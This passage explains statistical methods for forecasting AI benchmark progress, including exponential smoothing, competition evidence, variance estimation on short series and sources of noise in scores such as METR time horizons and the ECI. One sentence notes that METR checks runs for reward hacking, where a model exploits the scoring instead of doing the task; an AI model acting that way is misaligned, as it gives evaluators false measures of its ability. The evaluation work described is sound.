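The two approaches can still perform differently, because an analyst has to choose among ARIMA models using limited data. Gardner reports a simulation in which Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process and used a standard statistical criterion to choose the model. The chosen models forecast significantly worse than simple smoothing, even though the right model was among the candidates. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) also note that simple methods beat sophisticated ARIMA models in the early forecasting competitions. Because the frontier series is so short, considering more models would mostly increase the risk of choosing a wrong one.

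### Estimating the weights

Software usually picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared one-step errors on past data. The starting level and trend often come from a straight line fitted to the first part of the series, though some programs estimate them together with the weights. The damped trend method has five unknowns: α, β, φ, the starting level and the starting trend.

Chatfield warns against guessing the weights. In seven monthly economic series, the best level weight ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, well outside the values that forecasters then called typical. Each series had at least 72 observations. Fourteen quarterly values contain much less information, and quite different weights may fit them almost equally well.

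Smoothing weights that fit past data about equally well can produce opposite forecasts. Stata's manual *tssmooth hwinters* applies Holt's method to monthly sales of a book. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the method forecasts falling sales. With the best-fitting weights, α = 0.82 and β = 0.007, it forecasts rising sales, though its typical error on past data is only 7% smaller. A few recent months turned the trend negative under the larger β, while the trend stayed close to its long-run average under the smaller one.

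Such accidents average out over a large collection of series. Makridakis and Hibon (1991) tried various starting values and fitting criteria on 1,001 series, and by Gardner's account neither made much difference to average accuracy. They cautioned that this might not hold for an individual series, especially one with outliers. A forecaster of AI scores has only a few series, so reporting forecasts for a range of weights is safer.

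### How prediction intervals widen

Each future surprise partly carries over into the level, and in the trend methods into the slope as well. The errors therefore accumulate with the forecast horizon. For all the non-seasonal methods, the variance of the error h periods ahead is

σ²(1 + c₁² + c₂² + … + cₕ₋₁²),

where cⱼ is the effect of a one-point surprise on the score j periods later. For simple smoothing cⱼ is always α. For Holt's method it is α + jαβ, which keeps growing, because a surprise that changes the slope matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. For the damped trend it is α + αβ(φ + φ² + … + φʲ), which levels off.

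The 90% intervals below are for α = 0.5, β = 0.2, φ = 0.8 and a typical one-step error (σ) of 2 points.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | ±3.3 | ±4.4 | ±5.5 |
| Damped trend | ±3.3 | ±4.9 | ±7.1 |
| Holt | ±3.3 | ±5.2 | ±8.7 |

Real errors are usually larger than these formulas predict. The formulas assume that the model is correct and the estimated weights are exact, and they take σ from the same data the method was fitted to. Gardner expects intervals based on the normal distribution to be too narrow almost always, and reports that the intervals Hyndman and co-authors computed for two competitions were too narrow. A forecaster can instead base the interval on the errors of earlier forecasts at the same horizon. One such method of Gardner's came close to the intended coverage on competition data, although critics found some of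 its intervals too wide to be useful. A short series provides few past errors at a one-year horizon, and most of them come from overlapping periods.

Another problem is that a frontier series can't fall below its current record, but the forecast interval can extend below it because the normal distribution is symmetrical. Cutting off the impossible part is easy, but the remaining probabilities then no longer match the model that produced them.

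### The record in forecasting competitions

The best general evidence on these methods comes from competitions in which many methods forecast the same withheld data. Spyros Makridakis has organised several, known as the M competitions. M3, whose results he and Michèle Hibon published in 2000, used 3,003 time series. M4 compared 61 methods on 100,000 series, according to *The M4 Competition*.

The table gives the average error, where each error is a percentage of the average of the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better. The organisers adjusted seasonal series before applying these methods, including persistence.

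| Method | M3, all series | M3, yearly | M4, all series | M4, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 15.5 | 17.9 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Simple smoothing | 14.3 | 17.8 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| Holt | 14.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Damped trend | 13.6 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| Theta | 13.0 | 16.9 | 12.3 | 14.6 |

Theta, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos introduced in 2000, won the M3 competition. Hyndman and Billah later showed that it amounts to simple smoothing plus a constant amount of growth per period, equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the whole series. Gardner notes that nobody knows why half the slope should work better than any other fraction. Like the damped trend, Theta forecasts some growth, but less than the past slope implies.

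The yearly series are the closest in length to the frontier series. M3 had 645 of them, with a median of 19 observations, according to the data archive OpenML. On these short series, simple smoothing was barely better than persistence, and Holt's method was clearly worse, mostly because of its errors at longer horizons. One year ahead, Holt's error was 8.3%, slightly below the 8.5% of simple smoothing. Four years ahead, Holt's error was 22.0%, compared with 19.8% for simple smoothing and 19.3% for the damped trend. Forecasting quarterly AI scores a year ahead also means forecasting four steps ahead.

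The ranking depends partly on how the organisers measure errors, which *Explaining the results of the M3 forecasting competition* (Clements and Hendry, 2001) lists as one of the lessons of M3. M4 also scored each method's errors relative to the usual year-to-year change in a series. On yearly series, Holt's method did 11% better than simple smoothing by this measure, but about the same by M4's other measure. The damped trend beat both methods by either measure, and did 5% better than Holt's method by the one based on year-to-year change.

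Clements and Hendry also note that combining forecasts helps. A plain average of simple, Holt and damped forecasts had an error of 13.5% in M3 and 12.6% in M4, slightly better than the damped trend alone. The M4 winner, with an error of 11.4%, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once. That advantage is hard to reproduce for AI scores, because there are few frontier series and they tend to move together.

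### Why damping helps, and whether it would help here

The forecast error caused by a wrong slope estimate grows with the horizon. If the slope is half a point a quarter too high, a Holt forecast is 2 points too high after a year and 4 after two. Damping limits this error and allows for the chance that the trend will end, but it underestimates growth that does continue. In Gardner and McKenzie's original 1985 test, on the 1,001 series of the first M competition, the average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. The gap was small one period ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) and larger at 12 periods (16.7% against 19.9%).

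The method succeeds partly because it is flexible, since a fitted φ can be 1. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the method to all the M3 series and found that the best fit damped the growth in 84% of them. When they estimated the starting values from all the fitted data instead of the first five observations, the share fell to 70%. For yearly series, the same change raised the share with undamped growth from 29% to 43%. On short series, the way the starting values are estimated can therefore decide whether the forecast levels off.

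Competition series are a poor guide to AI scores in one respect, because most of them are economic. Of the 1,001 series in the first competition, 857 were company sales, industry sales or macroeconomic figures. Such series seldom grow as steadily or as fast as the METR time horizon, which more than triples in a year if it doubles every seven months. If φ measures how long trends last, the competitions show how long they last in sales and national accounts, but trends in AI progress may last for more or less time.

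Results for series with strong trends support the objection. In a sample of 111 series from the first competition, most of the 20 yearly ones rose or fell strongly. On those 20, the fitted method damped the trend in only about a fifth of cases and was about as accurate as Holt's method. When a strong trend continued, the forecasts of a commercial system that damped every series fell well below the data at long horizons. Gardner also describes 261 telecommunications series with consistent downward trends, on which exponential smoothing was less accurate than a method based on the median of past changes. The average ranking from mixed data does not apply to a group of series that share a persistent trend.

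Damping can improve forecasts even when a series grows steadily. The textbook chapter *Exponential Smoothing* compares damped forecasts with Holt's method on Singapore's yearly population from 1960 to 2017. With φ = 0.9, the mean absolute error was 9% lower than Holt's one year ahead and 4% lower five years ahead. With heavier damping (φ = 0.8), it was still lower one year ahead but 3% higher five years ahead.

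On the ECI, with a slope of 3.5 points a quarter, Holt's method forecasts 14 points of growth in a year, and damping with φ = 0.9 reduces that to 10.8. The damped forecast is 3.2 points too low if the pace holds, but 3.2 points closer than Holt's if growth stops. For the METR time horizon on a log scale, the same damping lowers the one-year forecast from 3.3 times today's horizon to 2.5 times.

Damping is better justified on a single benchmark, where growth has to slow as scores approach 100%. But the equations don't cap the damped forecast at 100%. If a benchmark score is at 80% and rising by 6 points a quarter, damping with φ = 0.8 produces a forecast that levels off at 104%.

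## What it means for noise to dominate

Random variation can be large compared with a quarter's progress but small compared with a year's, so whether noise dominates a series depends on the time span. It also depends on how the level moves.

### The variance ratio

The simplest model of a moving level is the one Muth studied in 1960, the local level model or random walk with noise:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

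μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Here μₜ is the true level in period t, εₜ is the noise in one score, and ηₜ is the real change since the last period. All the ε and η are independent and average zero. The ratio

q = variance of η / variance of ε

describes how noisy the series is. If the typical real change is 1 point a quarter and the typical noise is 5 points, q is 1/25, or 0.04.

The model came from a question in economics. Milton Friedman had estimated people's expected income with an exponentially weighted average of past income. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Muth worked backwards to find the conditions that would justify this method. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, shows that Muth's result already followed from Wold's 1938 thesis.

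The best smoothing weight follows from the way noise affects successive changes. A score that is too high by chance makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, so neighbouring changes have a negative correlation. In the local level model the correlation is −1/(q + 2). In the ARIMA(0,1,1) form of simple smoothing it is −(1 − α)/(1 + (1 − α)²). Setting the two equal gives q = α²/(1 − α), and solving for α gives

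α = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2.

For q = 0.04, the formula gives 0.181, which matches the value QuantEcon computes by a different method. The weight of 0.5 used in the earlier examples is best when q is also 0.5.

| q | Typical real change, relative to noise | Best α | Equally weighted scores with the same averaging effect | Typical error one period ahead, compared with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
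| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.2 | 7% lower |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 6.4 | 19% lower |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 20 | 26% lower |

In this model, the gain from smoothing over persistence can never exceed 29%, however small q is. A persistence forecast's error includes the noise in both the last score and the next one, and smoothing can only remove the first. The gain is much larger for estimating the underlying level. At q = 0.01, the smoothed estimate is 68% closer to the next true level than the latest score is.

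The model allows scores to fall, so it suits the best new score each quarter better than the record score to date, which cannot fall. It also has no trend, and it assumes that q is constant, which may not be true. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, lets q change over time and applies the model to inflation.

### Adding a slope

A frontier that rises steadily needs a slope, and the slope may change as well:

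μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + νₜ

νₜ = νₜ₋₁ + ζₜ

The slope νₜ is the real growth in period t, and ζₜ is the change in that growth. A second ratio, the variance of ζ divided by the variance of ε, measures how fast the slope changes compared with the noise. When this ratio is zero, the level follows a straight line.

Economists use the same model when they separate the trend in national output from short-term fluctuations with the Hodrick-Prescott filter. According to *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* (2020), for quarterly data they often set the noise variance at 1,600 times the variance of the slope changes. The typical noise is then 40 times the typical change in slope. The best weights for Holt's method at that setting are α = 0.20 and β = 0.11. If the noise variance is ten times the variance of the slope changes, the best weights rise to 0.55 and 0.38.

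### Dominance depends on the horizon

The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so its random part has a typical size of √2 × σ, where σ is the typical noise in one score. This is the same whether the scores are a month or three years apart. A steady slope of b points a period, by contrast, adds hb points over h periods. Noise dominates as long as

hb < √2 × σ, or h < 1.41σ/b.

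With noise of 2 points and growth of 0.5 points a quarter, the crossover comes after 5.7 quarters, when growth matches the random difference of 2.8 points between two scores. Growth over one quarter is well below that difference, while growth over two years is 4 points and exceeds it. On the ECI, recent monthly growth and the scatter around the trend line are both about 1.2 points, so growth exceeds the random difference between two scores in less than a month and a half.

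Statistical agencies have long used a similar measure. X-11, a program for seasonal adjustment, compares the average change in the trend with the average change in the random component over longer and longer spans. TIBCO's *X-11 Census Method II Seasonal Adjustment* describes the "month for cyclical dominance" as the span at which the two averages are about equal. The OECD uses this span to choose the length of the moving averages in its leading economic indicators.

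When the slope changes over time, uncertainty about the level grows more than proportionally with the horizon. If the slope typically changes by 0.5 points each quarter, future changes add a typical error of 0.5 points one quarter ahead, 2.7 points four quarters ahead and 7.1 points eight quarters ahead. Noise can be the main source of error at short horizons, but the slope usually overtakes it as the horizon lengthens.

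### How well a short series fixes the slope

For n equally spaced scores with independent noise around a straight line, the standard error of the fitted slope (its typical error) is

σ√(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

The error in estimated growth falls quickly as a series gets longer, because a longer series has more scores and gives growth more time to accumulate. Doubling the number of quarters reduces the error by nearly two-thirds. More frequent testing helps less. Twelve monthly scores leave three times as much uncertainty about yearly growth as twelve quarterly scores with the same noise.

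A forecaster who knows the level must then decide whether to add the estimated slope. At horizon h, leaving out a true slope of b causes an error of hb, while including the estimate causes a typical error of h times its standard error. Both errors are proportional to h, so at any horizon, adding the slope helps when the true slope is larger than the standard error. If the noise in one score is twice the growth per quarter, four quarters of data are enough. Seven are enough if the noise is five times the growth, and eleven if it is ten times.

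A forecaster can also add only part of the slope. If s is the standard error, the share that minimises the expected squared error is b²/(b² + s²). At the break-even point, where b = s, the best share is half. The Theta method uses half for every series, which is optimal here. The formula is also a reason to damp a poorly measured slope, even if the true slope will never change.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate the level too. The expected squared error of a fitted line, extended h periods and compared with the true level, is

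σ²(1/n + 12(h + (n − 1)/2)² / (n(n² − 1))).

For persistence it is σ² + h²b². The last two columns of the table show how large the true slope must be for the line to forecast more accurately than persistence.

| Quarterly scores | Standard error of slope | The same, if σ = 2 | Slope needed, 1 quarter ahead | Slope needed, 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71σ | 1.41 | 1.15σ | 0.86σ |
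| 6 | 0.24σ | 0.48 | any | 0.31σ |
| 12 | 0.08σ | 0.17 | any | any |

With 12 scores, a fitted line forecasts better than the latest score even when there is no growth, because it averages out so much of the noise in the level. With three scores and a one-year horizon, persistence, which uses the latest score as the forecast, is more accurate unless growth per quarter is nearly as large as the noise.

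By this standard, the ECI is an easy case. With scatter of about 1.2 points, three quarterly scores give an estimate of the slope with a standard error of 0.85 points per quarter, about 24% of the recent growth rate of 3.5 points per quarter. This calculation assumes that the noise is independent and the slope is constant, and it is unreliable if either assumption fails.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

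Suppose each score has an independent error with a typical size of σ, and all the scores also share an error with a typical size of τ. The average of n scores then has a typical error of

√(τ² + σ²/n).

With σ = 2 and τ = 1, the typical error is 2.2 points with one score, 1.4 with four and 1.1 with sixteen. More scores can't bring it below 1 point, because running the same model many times on a flawed set of questions doesn't remove the error those questions cause.

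The effect on the slope depends on when the error arises. An error that raises every score in the series by the same amount moves the whole line up without changing its slope. An error that starts partway through tilts the line. If a new version of a test raises scores by one point from the seventh of 12 quarters onwards, the fitted slope is too high by 0.13 points a quarter. A shared error that grows steadily is worse. If each new generation of models has seen more of the test questions in training, for example, the scores can rise in a straight line without any gain in ability, and no analysis of the scores alone can separate that rise from real progress.

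Shared errors also make the formulas above too optimistic. The scatter around a fitted line reflects only the error that differs from score to score, so a series with large shared errors can look very precise.

### Why software often finds no change in the trend

So far q has been a known number, but a forecaster has to estimate it. Most programs for these models use maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. On short, noisy series, the estimated variance of the real changes is often exactly zero, even when the true variance is not. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem.

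Three scores are enough to show why the program can report zero variance for the real changes. In the local level model, the correlation between successive changes lies between −0.5, when everything is noise, and 0, when there is no noise. Scores of 100, 103 and 101 change by +3 and −2, which gives an estimated correlation of −0.92. The model could match that correlation only if the variance of the real changes were negative. A variance can't be negative, so the program reports zero. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide for users of statistical software, gives the same explanation for longer series.

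Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1)*, derives a formula for the chance that q is estimated as zero, and the formula is exact for three scores. The chance is 50% when the level never changes and 44% when q is 1, meaning that real changes are as large as the noise. In most of the other cases, the two changes between the three scores go in the same direction, and the program estimates the noise as zero.

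A longer series reduces the chance of a zero estimate only slowly. Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, found that in large samples this chance depends on the number of observations times √q. The table applies their large-sample results to just 14 quarters, the length of the quarterly ECI series, so its figures are approximate. In one column the program estimates the unknown starting level as a fixed number, and in the other it treats that level as random with a very wide range. Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component*, had already found that this choice is crucial when the true q is zero.

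| True q | Chance of a zero estimate, starting level estimated | Chance of a zero estimate, starting level random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 59% |
| 0 | 96% | 66% |

At q = 0.1, a program that estimates the starting level would wrongly report a constant level about two-thirds of the time. An estimate of q = 0 would also be weak evidence that the level is constant, since that estimate is nearly as likely when the true q is 0.01 as when it is 0.

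In their own example, Stock and Watson applied the model to the growth rate of US output per person over 195 quarters, from 1947 to 1995, so the model's changing level represented trend growth. When the starting level was also estimated, maximum likelihood gave constant trend growth of 1.8% a year. The raw data averaged 2.5% a year before 1970 and 1.2% afterwards. An estimator designed to avoid the bias towards zero gave trend growth of about 2.3% in the 1950s and 1.4% in the early 1990s. The 90% intervals for the amount of change all included zero, so the data could not settle whether trend growth had changed, but the maximum likelihood estimate showed no change. A frontier series has less than a tenth as many quarters.

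In exponential smoothing programs, the same result can appear as a smoothing weight close to zero. SAS's *Smoothing Weights* notes that a level weight near zero in Holt's method implies a constant trend, and suggests that a model with a fixed trend might suit the data better. That advice is risky on a short series, because a fixed trend gives early growth as much influence as recent growth and makes the prediction intervals too narrow. In the earlier example with α = 0.5, setting β to zero instead of 0.2 shrinks the 90% interval eight quarters ahead from ±8.7 points to ±5.5.

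With 14 quarters, the variance is often estimated as zero even at q = 0.1, where the best smoothing weight is 0.27. Treating that series as constant would throw away most of what the latest scores show. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate* argues that this pile-up at zero is only a nuisance, and only when someone needs to tell a very small variance from zero. That is fair for a long series, where the two lead to similar forecasts.

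Some estimators are less prone to pile-up. Stock and Watson's starts with the result of a test for a constant level and finds the amount of change that would make that result the median outcome. When the number of observations times √q is 5, it returns zero about 24% of the time, compared with 35% or 65% for maximum likelihood. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Ito, Noda and Wada, 2017) proposes a regression method and describes its risk of pile-up as negligible. Neither method can add information that a short series lacks. A forecaster can instead try several plausible rates of change in the slope and see how much the forecast depends on them.

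### Two series with the same noise

The invented scores below show how much a changing slope matters. In the steady series, the true level rises by 1 point every quarter. In the wandering series, the slope goes up or down by half a point every quarter and averages about 1. Both series have the same noise, with a typical size of 1.8 points.

| Quarter | Noise | Steady level | Steady score | Wandering level | Wandering score |
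|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 101 | 99 | 101 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 | 102 | 103 | 102.5 | 103.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 103 | 100 | 104.5 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 104 | 104 | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | 2 | 105 | 107 | 107 | 109 |
| 6 | −1 | 106 | 105 | 107.5 | 106.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 107 | 110 | 107.5 | 110.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 9 | −2 | 109 | 107 | 108 | 106 |
| 10 | 1 | 110 | 111 | 108.5 | 109.5 |
| 11 | −1 | 111 | 110 | 109.5 | 108.5 |
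| 12 | 2 | 112 | 114 | 111 | 113 |

Noise dominates the changes from one quarter to the next. The steady score falls in five of the eleven quarters after the first, even though the level rises in all eleven. The series are also hard to tell apart by their scores, which never differ by more than 2 points.

A line fitted to all 12 scores has a slope of 1.15 in the steady series and 0.90 in the wandering one. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15 if the noise is independent and the true slope is constant. The true slope of the wandering series in quarter 12 is 1.5, four standard errors above the estimate. The standard error is misleading for this series because the true slope changes over time.

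The next table shows a backtest of year-ahead forecasts made after each of quarters 8 to 12. In quarters 13 to 16, the steady level continues to 116, while the wandering level is 112, 113.5, 115.5 and 117. The figures are mean absolute errors from the true level. Holt's method uses α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and starts from a level of 100 and a slope of 1.

| Method | Steady slope | Wandering slope | Wandering slope, without any noise |
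|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Line through all scores so far | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Line through the last four scores | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Holt | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

On the steady series, every method that estimates a slope beats persistence. Older scores improve the forecast: the line through all the scores has about half the error of the line through the last four. Holt's method does best, partly because it starts from the correct slope.

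The four-quarter line is no better than persistence on the wandering series. It reacts to recent changes in the slope but also to noise, and by the time it reflects a slowdown, the slope is rising again. The long line does well partly by luck, because the slope returned to its average. If growth had kept accelerating, forecasts based on the whole history would have fallen further and further behind.

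The last column separates the two sources of error. Removing all the noise from the steady series would reduce the error of Holt's method from 1.0 to zero. In the wandering series, it would reduce the error only from 2.4 to 2.0, even though noise accounts for most of the movement from one quarter to the next. Running each test more often would greatly improve year-ahead forecasts of the steady series, but would only slightly improve those of the wandering one.

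## How noisy AI benchmark scores are

A benchmark score depends on the questions in the test, chance in the model's answers, and the software and computers that run the test. More testing reduces the noise from some of these sources but not others, so a forecaster needs to know where the noise comes from as well as how large it is.

### The number of questions

Suppose a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a large pool, and a model would answer a share p of the pool correctly. With n independent questions, each tried once, the standard error of the score is

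√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model would get half the pool right, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The score will fall between about 42% and 58% nine times in ten. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for other cases.

| True score | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
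| 80% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The gap between two models' scores on the same test is often less noisy than these figures suggest, because both models answer the same easy and hard questions. If two models score 80% and 77% on the same 500 questions, treating the scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 2.6 points. But suppose the first model alone solves 6% of the questions, the second alone solves 3%, and both get the same result on the rest. Then the gap depends only on the 9% where their results differ, and its standard error is 1.3 points.

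Similar questions have the opposite effect, because each one adds less information. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of related tasks. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.5 and all families were the same size, the 230 tasks would provide about as much information as 120 independent ones. METR (2026) accounts for this with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. Each resample draws families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task.

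### Repeated runs of the same model

AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If pᵢ is the chance of success on question i, the variance in the formula above has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

Repeated runs reduce the first part, which comes from chance variation in the answers, but not the second, which comes from the choice of questions.

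On tasks near its METR time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on the mixed tasks is 50%, a third of the variance in its score comes from differences between runs and two-thirds from the choice of tasks. With 100 such tasks and one run of each, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points. METR launches six runs per task, which would reduce the error to 4.2 points. More runs could not reduce it below 4.1 points.

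The choice of tasks matters less for a forecast of the next score on the same benchmark, because the next model will be tested on the same tasks. In this example, variation between runs alone contributes 2.9 points of noise with one run per task and 1.2 points with six. A forecast of general ability has to allow for error from both the runs and the choice of tasks.

### Luck in training

Luck in training affects a model's score, and repeated tests of the finished model can't show by how much. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), measured this effect by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of models with a billion parameters spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints.

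They also trained 20 models of that size, changing only the random starting values in ten of them and only the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between the last checkpoints of a single model. The team therefore used checkpoint variation to measure noise, because it requires no extra training.

Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread between the best and worst of a group of similar models by the typical variation between a model's last checkpoints, with each measured relative to the average score. The ratio does not take time into account, so it does not measure whether progress outpaces noise. For 25 models that differed in their training data, the ratio was 27.9 on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA and 9.8 on the exam questions of MMLU. It was 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which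 means the gap between the best and worst models was barely larger than the typical variation between one model's last checkpoints.

These models were far weaker than today's frontier models, so the ratios do not apply directly to current ones. But the ratios differed so much between benchmarks that assuming the same noise for all of them would be risky. Using more questions does not always raise the ratio. Heineman and colleagues found that a set of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full test. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

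Training luck is part of release variation, because it stays with the released model however many times the model is tested. Release variation also has more ordinary causes, such as model size. Two November 2025 releases in Epoch AI's data show this variation clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had an ECI of 149.63, slightly lower than GPT-5 three months earlier, although the trend had risen by 3.8 points in between. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out five days later and scored 153.06. The 3.4-point gap between the two is 2.6 standard errors even if the errors in their scores are independent, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain it.

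### Software and computers

A model's score can depend on the software that passes it the questions and, on longer tasks, lets it use tools. EconoTimes (2026) reports an extreme case from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with what it calls a Provider Adapter. The 37-point difference is more than seven times the largest standard error in the table above. If a frontier series switched from one setup to the other, it would jump without any new model.

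METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software for each model, and makes changes if the model fails for spurious reasons. After the main test, reviewers check runs that may involve reward hacking, where a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. These steps make the scores fairer, but they rely on human judgement, which adds uncertainty that the binomial formula does not include.

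Prompts, the amount of reasoning a model may do and the company that hosts it can also affect the score. For the ECI, Epoch AI keeps the highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort and host. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the most a model can do, but it favours lucky results. If five settings are equally good and each score has independent noise of 2 points, the best of the five will be 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of two 1.1 points. A constant excess does not affect the trend, but the excess grows if testers try more settings on newer models.

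Computer failures also distort scores. Suppose 3% of runs crash for lack of memory and count as failures. A model with a true score of 80% then gets 77.6% on average, and repeating the test on the same machines gives the same drop. This 2.4-point drop is larger than the standard error of a 500-question test. METR's main test involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing.

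In January 2026, METR remeasured 14 models with new testing software and its enlarged set of tasks. The new time horizons were generally within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals typically extended a factor of two in each direction, so the result rules out only large effects from the new software and tasks.

### Faulty questions and the choice of tests

Some benchmark questions have wrong answers in the scoring key or other faults. In the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the questions in the first three tiers and 40% in the fourth were faulty. Epoch AI corrects for this by rescaling scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. With 43% of the questions faulty, a raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 57 = 70%. The correction also multiplies the noise by 1.75, so a standard error of 2 points becomes 3.5. If the true error rate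 were 38%, the corrected score should be 65% instead of 70%, and every other model's corrected score would also be too high.

The choice of benchmarks can change which model appears to lead. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both score 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the ECI, Lee put Astra first at 166, with Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. The Intelligence Index therefore shows no progress from Sol to Astra, while the ECI shows a 4-point gain, which is more than three months of progress at the recent pace.

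This is partly because models are stronger in some subjects than in others. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics benchmarks alone, but on Epoch's software engineering benchmarks it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. Adding more questions on the same subjects would measure these differences more precisely, but would not settle how much weight each subject should have.

### Uncertainty near the limit of a test

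The binomial error shrinks as scores approach 100%, which can make a nearly solved benchmark look precise. The uncertainty about ability grows, however, because large differences in ability produce only small differences in the score. Under the ECI formula, the expected score rises by k × p(1 − p) for each extra point of capability. Dividing the error in the score by that slope gives an approximate standard error for the capability of

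1 / (k√(n × p(1 − p))).

The next table uses a single benchmark with 100 questions and a steepness k of 0.2, close to the value that Epoch AI's figures for ARC-AGI imply.

| Expected score | Standard error of the score, in percentage points | Standard error of capability, in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A model that answered all 100 questions correctly would have no upper limit on its estimated capability. The ECI reduces this problem by adding harder benchmarks.

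METR's time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the interval is so wide because the test is nearly saturated. METR estimates that only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is more than twice the length of any task in the test.

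The interval spans 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, that is about two years of progress, and the horizon grows by 0.43 doublings in a quarter and 1.7 in a year. If the interval is roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the standard error is 0.93 doublings. If two models' horizons had independent errors of this size, the models would have to be about nine months apart for the growth between them to equal the standard error of the difference between their horizons.

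METR also tested how much the result depends on the way it analyses the data. The published figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, and each change to the analysis in the table below lowers it.

| Change | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 hours |
| Use the same curve slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
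| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The first result seems backwards because a better record on short tasks produces a shorter horizon. The standard curve gives failure on a very short task almost no probability, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR's shared-slope version does not estimate a separate slope for each model, and it best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

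The drop when public tasks are removed comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a benchmark that contributes five machine-learning research problems to METR's set. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The human task times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When no one has completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of tasks that appear very long are often overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR calls its correction for this very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in frontier models' horizons between zero and 60%.

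According to METR's analysis, noise in the task times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it also inflates the recent trend. If the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is right, its published horizon is 0.65 doublings too high, which is more than four months of growth at a rate of one doubling every seven months.

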